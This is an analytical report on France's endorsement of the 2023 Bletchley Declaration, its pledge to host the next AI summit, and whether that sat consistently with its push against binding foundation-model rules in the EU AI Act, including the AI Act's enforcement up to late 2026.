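# France's Signing of the Bletchley Declaration and Its Pledge to Host the Next AI Summit

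## What France endorsed and promised at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding statement on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries, including France, and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. France also agreed to host the next in-person summit in a year's time. Eight days later, its negotiators opposed binding rules for the large AI models behind chatbots. The promised summit took place in Paris in February 2025, with a different name and a wider agenda. Whether France kept its word depends on what it had committed to, and the documents from Bletchley are not all consistent about this.

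### The summit and who spoke for France

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the summit. In a speech on 26 October he argued that AI was developing at unprecedented speed and that countries would have to address its risks if they wanted its benefits. Over the summer, he had also wanted Britain to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* (2023). The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society groups.

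Emmanuel Macron and Joe Biden did not attend. Biden sent his vice president, Kamala Harris, and Downing Street denied that world leaders were snubbing the event. Bruno Le Maire, the minister for the economy and finance, spoke for France. He had met his German and Italian counterparts in Rome on 30 October. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs, had also decided to attend. A week earlier, Le Monde reported in *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l’IA* (2023) that Barrot saw the British focus on extreme risks as complementary to the EU's AI Act.

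The AI Act is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU's institutions were still negotiating it when the summit met. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. By October 2023, the negotiators were also working on duties for the largest general-purpose models.

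Those models go by several names. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a very broad body of data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024), from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, gives the example of GPT-4, which powers ChatGPT but could also be used in a system that sorts parcels by address. "Frontier AI" is a narrower term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. The countries at Bletchley extended it to some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. Le Monde pointed out that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had used the term earlier in 2023 when they founded an association for makers of the most powerful models.

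### The text of the declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, runs to about three pages. The countries began with the benefits of AI and the harms it can already do in housing, employment, health and justice. They listed bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content among the matters that need attention, and called all of these "critically important".

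The countries then placed "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, where people might misuse a model on purpose, or developers might lose control of one because its behaviour departs from what humans intended. They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the power of frontier systems to amplify disinformation. In the text's strongest sentence, they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the models' most significant capabilities. The published text records no reservation by France or any other country.

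The countries therefore said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, above all when their systems are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". Developers are to meet this responsibility through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The countries also encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. The countries did not settle whether any of this should be compulsory, so a government could act on the passage by writing tests into law or by leaving companies to run their own.

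For themselves the governments set an agenda in two parts:

- They would identify the risks that concern them all, and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks that keeps pace as capabilities grow.
- They would build "respective risk-based policies" in their own countries. The countries included under this more transparency from private developers, metrics for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and expertise within the public sector.

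They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. All the countries present welcomed a British plan for a report on the state of the science. The Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio would chair it, and its advisory panel would include representatives from the participating countries.

Almost every one of these undertakings has a qualifier. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times. The second part of the agenda acknowledges that approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". An earlier, broader passage says countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance and regulation that maximises benefits and takes risks into account. It adds that cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct may be relevant. The declaration still warns of catastrophic harm,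 so a government could find support in it for strict rules as well as for light rules or voluntary codes.

### What "signing" amounted to

British ministers told Parliament on 9 November that the declaration had been "signed by 28 governments" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The published text has no signatures. It ends with a list of the 28 countries and the EU under the words "The countries represented were". "Endorsed" is more accurate, and British officials used that verb in their press release on the day of the declaration.

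The text also lacks treaty provisions such as a ratification procedure, deadlines, a duty to report on progress, a body to check compliance and penalties for non-compliance. So joining was simple. When New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, the British government recorded it in a single line under the list of countries.

Observers differed over how much weight to give the declaration. Computer Weekly called it non-binding in *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*. Michael Frank described it as "a statement of intent" in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The Institut Montaigne went further, writing that 28 countries, including France, had committed themselves to bringing AI under control by evaluating risks and adopting risk-based governance measures.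 These readings are compatible, because France made a political commitment that had real content but no legal force. It could ignore the declaration without breaking any law or facing sanctions, though it might have to explain itself to the 28 other parties.

### The promise to host

The declaration does not include France's pledge to host the next summit. The countries wrote only that they would cooperate through "future international AI Safety Summits", among other things, and that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024", without naming a host, city or month.

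The UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), announced that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would then host the next in-person summit "in a year from now". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had already announced this in her opening remarks, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News, *South Korea and France to host next two AI Safety Summits*. Reuters counted the French meeting as the third summit, while French ministers called it the second because they didn't count the online one.

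The Korean meeting was an interim one between the two large summits. Frank, writing for CSIS, expected it to take place in spring 2024, monitor progress on the declaration's principles, and feed into the French summit that autumn. Participants at Bletchley had also put off several more ambitious policy ideas to the Korean and French meetings.

In the same press release, an unnamed spokesperson for the French Presidency said the French authorities welcomed the cycle of work begun at the summit, and described its purpose as studying and dealing with "the risks that certain Frontier AI models could cause". France was ready to take part in this long-term effort and "will be happy to host the next in person Summit". The spokesperson clearly accepted the role of host and linked it to the risks of frontier models, but gave no date. The one-year interval between the summits comes from the surrounding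 British text, which France evidently did not correct. British ministers repeated the interval to Parliament a week later.

The French government's announcement was no more specific. In a press release quoted by Fox News, Barrot called the summit an opportunity to develop international cooperation on security, "a crucial issue for the years to come", and said it was natural for France to host the second edition. He also described France as a European leader in AI. In the same release, Le Maire first called AI a lever for innovation that Europe should exploit to the full, and pointed to a French pledge of €500 million to support world-class AI companies. He then acknowledged that "certain developments and uses of AI pose security risks" and said countries could best deal with them together. Fox News noted that France did not say when the summit would take place, and that Le Maire's office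 stressed it would keep to the EU's overall strategy for governing AI.

France firmly pledged to host the next in-person meeting in the series. Britain supplied the wording on timing, which France accepted but did not repeat. The Presidency had indicated an agenda in a subordinate clause, but no document bound France to it.

### The statement on safety testing

On 2 November a smaller group met and reached conclusions that bear more directly on what governments might do about particular models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of those conclusions, lists ten countries, including France, as participants, along with the EU and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the French start-up Mistral AI. China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before, is not listed.

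The participants agreed on the need to assess the risks of new frontier models rigorously before and after deployment. Developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and governments for the overall framework in their countries. Governments also recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models that companies develop on their territory. These evaluations should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society.

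The governments' commitments to act on this are looser. They "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in public capacity for testing and safety research. They "will plan to" work with one another, share evaluation results where they can do so safely, exchange staff, and move towards common testing methods and, in time, common standards. The UK government described the same session in stronger terms. It wrote in its summary of the summit that the countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before their release, and ministers told Parliament of a joint agreement to test frontier models before and after release. The statement itself supports only an agreement that such testing should happen and a set of plans to prepare for it.

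Under this division of labour, at least on paper, the French government would have to ensure that somebody outside Mistral evaluated any frontier model the company built. Probably no Mistral model met the definition in November 2023. Frank described the company as young, well funded and focused on smaller, more efficient models that it released as open source, though he also thought it potentially world-leading. Mistral was also not one of the seven developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, that the British government credited with publishing safety policies before the summit.

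Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution to the testing plan, and the United States announced one as well. France had no equivalent. In January 2024 the Institut Montaigne noted that Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced such institutes and said France was now behind. It urged the government to set up an evaluation centre that year, as the first step towards a French AI authority. It had been recommending something similar since April 2023, so it was not a neutral judge, but it was right that France was behind.

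### How Le Maire presented the summit

Speaking to reporters on the final day, Le Maire called the event "a very positive achievement" for Sunak. He told Computer Weekly that the purpose of the day had been to define fair rules that would avoid the most significant risks, and that states and companies should put the "first pillars" in place together. But he said that innovation must come before regulation, and that the rules should create the conditions for a "European OpenAI" to emerge. He defended the invitation to China as "a fair and wise decision", in line with a long-standing French policy of engagement, and declined to discuss the human rights records of the countries involved.

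Le Maire had already set out this order of priorities on 5 October, at a conference of the public investment bank Bpifrance. He urged his audience to think first about "innovating, investing and developing" rather than regulating and controlling, as Bloomberg Law reported in *France’s Le Maire Calls for Increased Tech Innovation Investment* (2023). At Bletchley he said it would be "a failure for all of us" if a single country held all the technologies, companies and skills. He complained that the American chipmaker Nvidia controlled 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that AI developers depend on. Bloomberg Law reported his warning of "growing inequalities" between countries in *France’s Le Maire Says Nvidia’s AI Dominance Stifles Competition* (2023).

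He spoke about the risks differently from the declaration. "Nobody really knows what the risks on the longer term might be," he told reporters, and he called for humility. According to the French news site CSActu, he wanted governments to focus on short-term risks until the summit in France, and he named disinformation, the effect of AI on jobs, and the concentration of the technology in a few private hands. The declaration mentions disinformation and lists employment among the areas where AI already poses risks, but it does not mention market concentration.

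Others shared Le Maire's view. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Le Monde before the summit that large companies had an interest in talking about distant, existential risks because it drew attention away from immediate problems. After the summit, the French think tank IRIS argued in *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023) that the agenda favoured the industry's giants, since licensing rules aimed at apocalyptic dangers would slow down their open-source competitors. Participants at Bletchley had also disagreed about which risks should come first, so Le Maire's ranking was within the range of opinion there. But his emphasis differed from that of the Presidency's acceptance the day before, which had mentioned only the risks of frontier models.

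## France's opposition to binding foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

When Le Maire told reporters at Bletchley that innovation must come before regulation, he was repeating a position France had held for at least five months. It took shape in June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) explains that the Commission's original proposal had no rules for foundation models. The Parliament added an article that placed duties on all foundation models, whatever the risk of their eventual use.

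### The French position before Bletchley

Macron discussed the subject that month at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, which had just raised €105 million, was among the entrepreneurs on stage with him. Mensch said that regulation was necessary but that the Parliament's approach carried "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation", according to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). Macron largely agreed. The law firm Kramer Levin's *France's Take on Artificial Intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes him as saying that the worst outcome would be for Europe to invest much less than the United States and China, fail to create champions, and "decide to start with regulation". He still called for "smart" rules and complained that Europe was regulating too slowly, according to Newsday's *France's Macron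 wants to boost AI, calls for rules* (2023).

Barrot called the Parliament's position "excessive" and warned that Europe could end up depending on foreign models, according to AI Business in *France: EU AI Act is 'Excessive,' Harms Innovation*. Cédric O, a former digital minister, said the Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits" European large language models.

When France chaired the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in the first half of 2022, the Council's draft extended some duties to general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems. A presidency brokers between all the governments, so the draft is only weak evidence of what France itself wanted, but France had evidently not yet ruled out such duties.

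On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration, Le Maire met Robert Habeck of Germany, Adolfo Urso of Italy and industry representatives in Rome. The Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale* reproduces the ministers' joint statement. They welcomed progress on the AI Act and committed to an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" with fewer administrative burdens. They mentioned foundation models only as something Europeans should develop. Habeck came closest to the later objection when he said rules should apply "where specific risks arise in application". Le Maire said the coming European law would mitigate the risks. At the press conference, he said the United States had invested €50 billion in AI the year before, compared with €10 billion for China and €5 billion for the EU, according to The Peninsula's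 *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023).

France had therefore called for light regulation before it endorsed the declaration, but the Rome statement did not reject binding rules for foundation models.

### How the negotiations broke down

By then the AI Act was in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law. After the session of 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with some duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The Parliament had dropped its demand for the same rules for all foundation models. The stricter duties would have applied mainly to companies from outside Europe.

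Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, presented a draft along these lines on 5 November and a proposal on enforcement two days later. It also wanted to abolish the exemptions for open-source models, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe (Mangin, in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*). That change would have affected Mistral, which had open-source models, even if the company never reached the upper tier.

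On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's working party on telecommunications, France, Germany and Italy objected to any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's negotiators then ended a technical meeting two hours early because they saw nothing left to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven place both events on the 9th, but Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, dated the walkout to Friday the 10th in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Zenner said he would have given the law a 0% to 10% chance of passing in time when he left the room, but was back to 50% by the following Wednesday.

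Macron publicly backed the objection on 17 November. In a video message to a start-up event, he said the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The next day France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper, an informal document governments use to set out a position during EU negotiations. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn, which is fair compared with the near-agreement of October, but it was a harder version of the view Macron and Barrot had expressed in June.

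On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept the tiers and softened the duties. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that on 27 November the Spanish presidency told the Parliament it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. With nine days left before the final session, the presidency was effectively negotiating from the French, German and Italian position. The Parliament would accept a code, but only alongside basic information duties for all providers and binding rules on testing, evaluation and cybersecurity for models that posed systemic risks.

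### What the three governments proposed

Italy, France and Germany's roughly two-page non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, repeats the Rome statement's clause on reducing administrative burdens word for word. The three governments supported the AI Act as a whole, and argued mainly that it should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such" because, they said, the risks lie in how people use AI systems. They were willing to regulate general-purpose AI *systems*, finished products such as chatbots, but not the underlying models.

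The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would follow codes of conduct, which could draw on principles the G7 had agreed. The compulsory part was a model card for every foundation model, a document explaining how the model works, what it can do and its limits. The card could include, for example, the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. All of this would follow "best practices within the developers community", so the industry would largely set its own standard.

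An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would be able to report breaches to the body, which should make suspected violations public. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches during an observation period of unstated length, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after an impact assessment.

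The Spanish proposals went much further. Kohn and van Neerven describe the draft of 5 November, and Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes the enforcement plan of 7 November.

| Matter | Spanish proposals, 5 and 7 November | Joint non-paper, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Basic duties for all foundation models, stricter ones for the most powerful | The same duties for all |
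| Documentation | Technical documentation on performance and limits | Model card |
| Copyright | Proof of compliance | Nothing |
| Registration | Most powerful models in a public EU database | Nothing |
| Systemic risk | Assessment for the most powerful models | Nothing |
| Red-teaming | Adversarial evaluation of high-impact models by internal or qualified external teams | Results listed as an example of model card content |
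| Audits | For the most powerful models | Nothing |
| Supervision | Commission investigates and can demand access to a model | A governance body could check model cards |
| Penalties | Commission can order compliance or impose sanctions | None at first, possible later |

The two sides were close on documentation. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) found that transparency was common to the positions of the Parliament, Spain and the three governments. They were far apart on whether anyone outside the company would examine a powerful model and on what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules. The non-paper's "mandatory" requirements had little force as long as a developer that refused to publish a model card faced only bad publicity.

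### The reasons France gave

The three governments' main argument was competitiveness. They wanted European companies to emerge in "the global race of AI", and they thought "un-tested norms" would hinder them. They also called legal certainty and predictability "of utmost importance".

The three governments did not explain in the non-paper why they opposed two tiers, although tiers would have spared most European start-ups the heavier duties. According to a Reuters report cited in Euronews' *EU AI Act*, the Parliament had proposed that the code of conduct should at first bind only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments feared that customers would then trust the smaller European providers less, so they wanted the rules to bind everyone. This is a coherent argument for equal treatment but not for weak rules, since the same concern about trust would support binding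 duties for all.

The claim about costs was also open to dispute. The Stanford researchers judged that each of the proposed transparency duties for all models would add minimal or moderate cost, because developers already collect most of the information. They did not count legal fees and could not estimate the cost of the stricter tier. They also called it "myopic" to leave every burden to the companies that build applications, since model developers often have more bargaining power in contracts with them. An association of small and medium-sized digital companies, many of which presumably bought models rather than building them, also asked for requirements on foundation models.

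The non-paper gave developers no legal certainty about when sanctions might come or what they would be. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, later defended the Act on the same grounds, saying it "creates predictability and legal certainty", ANSA reported.

### Mistral and Cédric O

Many observers thought France was really protecting Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying, gives the fullest account. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital policy department. Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also had dinner with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the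 state" make an announcement based on it the next.

According to the group, Cédric O was Mistral's main lobbyist. As digital minister in 2022, he had said that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American one. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. He and Mensch both sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI. The group writes that France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government or own shares in technology companies after he left office. It also cites reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million. In the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that "Cédric O and Mistral influenced the French government's position", PYMNTS reported.

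Mensch argued the company's case openly and on principle. In October 2023 he compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which can be used to write malware or useful software, and said that application developers should make their applications safe (Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023)). He repeated the comparison in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted on 16 November: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He added that nothing in the behaviour of foundation models justified a change in the regulatory framework. The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike a programming language, can supply its users with know-how, and an application developer who rents a model may be unable to find out what know-how it contains or remove it.

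Macron said at the start-up event that regulation should target uses, not technologies, one day after Willison posted Mensch's words. The timing suggests a connection, and the meetings show that Mistral had unusual access, but this evidence does not show that Mistral created the French position. Macron had wanted France to lead in AI since 2018, and the German government was making the same argument about applications, which the German start-up Aleph Alpha was lobbying for. More probably, Mistral gave ministers who already disliked the Parliament's text a precise objection to foundation-model rules and a French company to defend.

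Suspicion grew in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

### The December deal

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December, and the negotiators settled the question of foundation models within the first 22 hours. They reached a deal on the whole law late on 8 December. Agence Europe concluded that, on foundation models, "the European Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed".

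Under the deal, all providers of general-purpose AI models have to keep technical documentation up to date, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate their models and carry out adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- ensure adequate cybersecurity
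- report on energy efficiency.

A breach can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. Open-source models are exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risks.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft dated 6 December, sets stricter duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The countries at Bletchley defined frontier AI in much the same way. The draft presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The provider of a model above this threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception, while the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.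 According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024, so the stricter duties did not yet apply to Mistral.

France got some of what it wanted. The deal kept codes of conduct in the form of codes of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the law. The drafters also reminded themselves in a footnote to mention model cards as a possible form of documentation. The draft's obligations for models with systemic risk do not include a duty to admit outside auditors, which the Stanford researchers had attributed to the Spanish position. Corporate Europe Observatory, comparing the deal with the Parliament's June text, therefore called the French-German-Italian front "largely successful". Compared with the non-paper, however, the deal went against France on the points it had stated most firmly, because the law regulates the models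 themselves, in two tiers, with fines.

Mensch later told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", but Macron was more critical. In Toulouse on 11 December he called the rules "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). He said Europe risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented, pointed out that the British would face no such restrictions, and suggested reopening the rules if Europe lost its leading companies because of them.

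France nonetheless voted for the text when the member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024, as the authors' rights organisation CISAC noted when it republished the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). Two weeks later, at the opening of a Google AI hub in Paris, Le Maire again criticised the European habit of regulating before innovating (*Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub IA*, 2024). The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, according to ERTICO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) act*.

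### The rules in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission published the final code of practice shortly before that date. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the code covers transparency, copyright and safety and is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. This reverses the order in the non-paper, in which the code would have come first and binding penalties perhaps later.

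The Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce the duties. France had also asked for an observation period, but the law ended this one on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had proved repeated breaches. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

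Enforcement may still be limited in practice. When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which 高 (2026) summarises in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The package postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. 高 does not attribute the delays to France or any other government. The delays affect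 rules on the uses of AI, which France said in 2023 were the right thing to regulate, while the duties on models that France had opposed took effect on schedule.

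## Did the AI Act position contradict the declaration?

Eight days after France endorsed a warning about the capabilities of frontier models, its negotiators objected to any rules for foundation models. Many people criticized that objection in November 2023, but only a few connected it with Bletchley, and they disagreed about how the two were connected.

### Who drew the link

In an opinion piece of 15 November, *Not regulating AI should be out of the question*, Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wrote that France and Germany were resisting regulation just when the United States, through an executive order, and Britain, at its summit, had raised concerns about "these very same artificial intelligence systems". He did not mention that France and Germany had themselves endorsed the concerns raised in Britain, which was inconsistent with their resistance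 to regulation.

*Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also compares the two events. World leaders at Bletchley Park had just discussed frontier models that could pose serious risks, and now France, Germany and Italy wanted to exempt foundation models. The paper calls the likely result "paradoxical" because the companies with the riskiest technology would be the least regulated.

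Hadrien Pouget (2024) made the most direct version of this criticism eight months later in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He wrote that France had signed international declarations about grave threats from AI but "has downplayed those risks at the same time", and that it had almost sunk the AI Act. He accepted that reasonable people can disagree about how severe and how close the risks are. He criticised a pattern of behaviour and did not identify a passage of the declaration that France had breached.

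GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* presented France's position on the AI Act as following from the declaration. It described the declaration as light-touch and said that France, Germany and Italy had now "brought that thinking to EU negotiations". The declaration did not give rise to that position, because Macron and Barrot had criticised the Parliament's text in June, before the declaration was signed. But the article fairly describes how much room the declaration left, which weakens the claim that France broke its word.

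### Critics of the proposal itself

Most critics argued that the non-paper was bad policy, regardless of what France had endorsed before. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), Agnes Callamard, the organisation's secretary general, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to escape accountability. Experts also signed an open letter to Macron and the leaders of Germany and Italy, AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), which Euronews (2023) covered. They said they were "shocked" by a position that they thought served non-European interests.

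The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* makes the most thorough argument. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, mentioned Britain's work on the subject only in passing. It argued that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so the models are already products. The developer's choices of data and design affect every application that others build on the model. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a biased model can't retrain the model and may never find out where the bias came from. Tests for cybersecurity or predictability therefore have to start with the model.

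Fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), made the same case from the customers' side in a Le Monde op-ed, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*. They warned that European industry, and not the suppliers, could end up liable for unreliable models. They wanted independent experts to test models before release and regularly afterwards. The op-ed does not mention the declaration, although Yoshua Bengio was chosen to chair the scientific report that the countries at Bletchley had welcomed. The signatories wrote only that Europe would be retreating just as China, Britain and the United States were committing themselves.

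The critics also doubted that codes of conduct would work. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation and that the Commission could do nothing about it. It added that model cards dated from 2019 and were already common, so requiring them would change little. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without a means of enforcement.

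In *Last minute national objections to the EU's AI Act are a mistake*, Sayeedi (2023) gave the French argument more credit, accepting that Europe lagged behind the United States and that heavy regulation might make it harder to catch up. But Sayeedi argued that the EU could amend the law later if it proved too strict, and that governments that wanted a European rival to ChatGPT could fund research instead of waiving oversight.

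All of this bears on whether France was right. Whether it was consistent depends on the wording of what it endorsed.

### The two texts compared

In the declaration published by the UK government, the countries at Bletchley traced the potential for catastrophic harm to "the most significant capabilities of these AI models". Seventeen days later, Italy, France and Germany wrote that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself. The two statements overlap but are hard to reconcile. The declaration named two routes to harm, deliberate misuse and loss of control. Misuse fits the three governments' focus on how AI is used, but loss of control arises from how the model itself behaves. The three governments were not entirely consistent either. They wanted codes of conduct to protect foundation models "against abuse" and listed security testing as possible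 content for a model card, which makes little sense if a model carries no risk until someone builds an application on it.

France's preference for a code of conduct over a law did not contradict the declaration. The countries at Bletchley had noted the relevance of "common principles and codes of conduct" and accepted that national approaches might differ. DailyAI's *France, Germany, Italy agree to regulate AI but UK declines* (2023) notes that Britain, the summit's host, was itself declining to legislate that same month.

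France's position is hardest to defend on the question of who tests the models. The declaration calls for safety tests and evaluations but doesn't assign them to anyone outside the company. In the Safety Testing statement, which the UK government issued the next day, governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment. In its press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety "solely with the companies". Computer Weekly reported a consensus at the summit that AI firms could no longer be left to evaluate their own models.

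The non-paper would largely have left developers to assess themselves. They would write their own model cards, a governance body "could check" them, and nobody else would have to test the models. France could argue that this was consistent with the Safety Testing statement, which ties external evaluations to "locally applicable legal frameworks". But the AI Act was about to become that framework in France, and France was arguing against writing external evaluation into it.

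The two positions also conflict over the most powerful models. The Bletchley Declaration gave developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The three governments wrote that they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models", so a start-up's small model and the most capable model in the world would have needed the same model card. France did not breach the declaration, which did not require governments to put the stronger responsibility into law. But a voluntary code can also set stricter standards for the most powerful models, so opposition to binding rules does not explain why the three governments rejected tiers.

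Daniel Privitera, who headed a German centre on AI risks, told Visser (*AI Act*, 2023) that the EU should limit strict rules to the most powerful models. That would have matched the emphasis at Bletchley while, at the time, largely exempting Mistral from them.

### France's best reply

France can first point out that Barrot and Macron had criticised the Parliament's text months before the summit, and that Le Maire put innovation before regulation at the summit itself. On 17 November, Macron asked for regulation that was "controlled, not punitive", according to Manila Bulletin.

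More than a year later, in January 2025, Barrot, by then foreign minister, was still defending France's opposition to parts of the Act. According to the National Assembly's record of the exchange, *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*, he said the provisions would have left Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools, and that some of them intruded on national security, which belongs to the member states. He added that whoever designs a tool always has more influence over its use than whoever regulates it. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* traced the country's business-friendly line in 2025 back to late 2023.

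This record shows that France was not saying one thing in England and another in Brussels. But it doesn't reconcile the texts, and it makes the endorsement harder to explain, because ministers who had objected to the Parliament's rules for foundation models since June endorsed, on France's behalf and with no recorded reservation, a declaration that attributed the gravest risks to the models' capabilities.

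The second part of the reply is that France supported the AI Act as a whole. Constance Le Grip (2023), a member of parliament for Macron's party, made a sympathetic version of this argument on 15 November in *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*. In a single speech to the National Assembly's European affairs committee, she presented the Bletchley summit, the coming summit in Paris, the G7's work on a code of conduct and the AI Act as parts of one effort to govern AI. She welcomed the duties on high-risk uses and said that rules for foundation models had to rest on proven risks.

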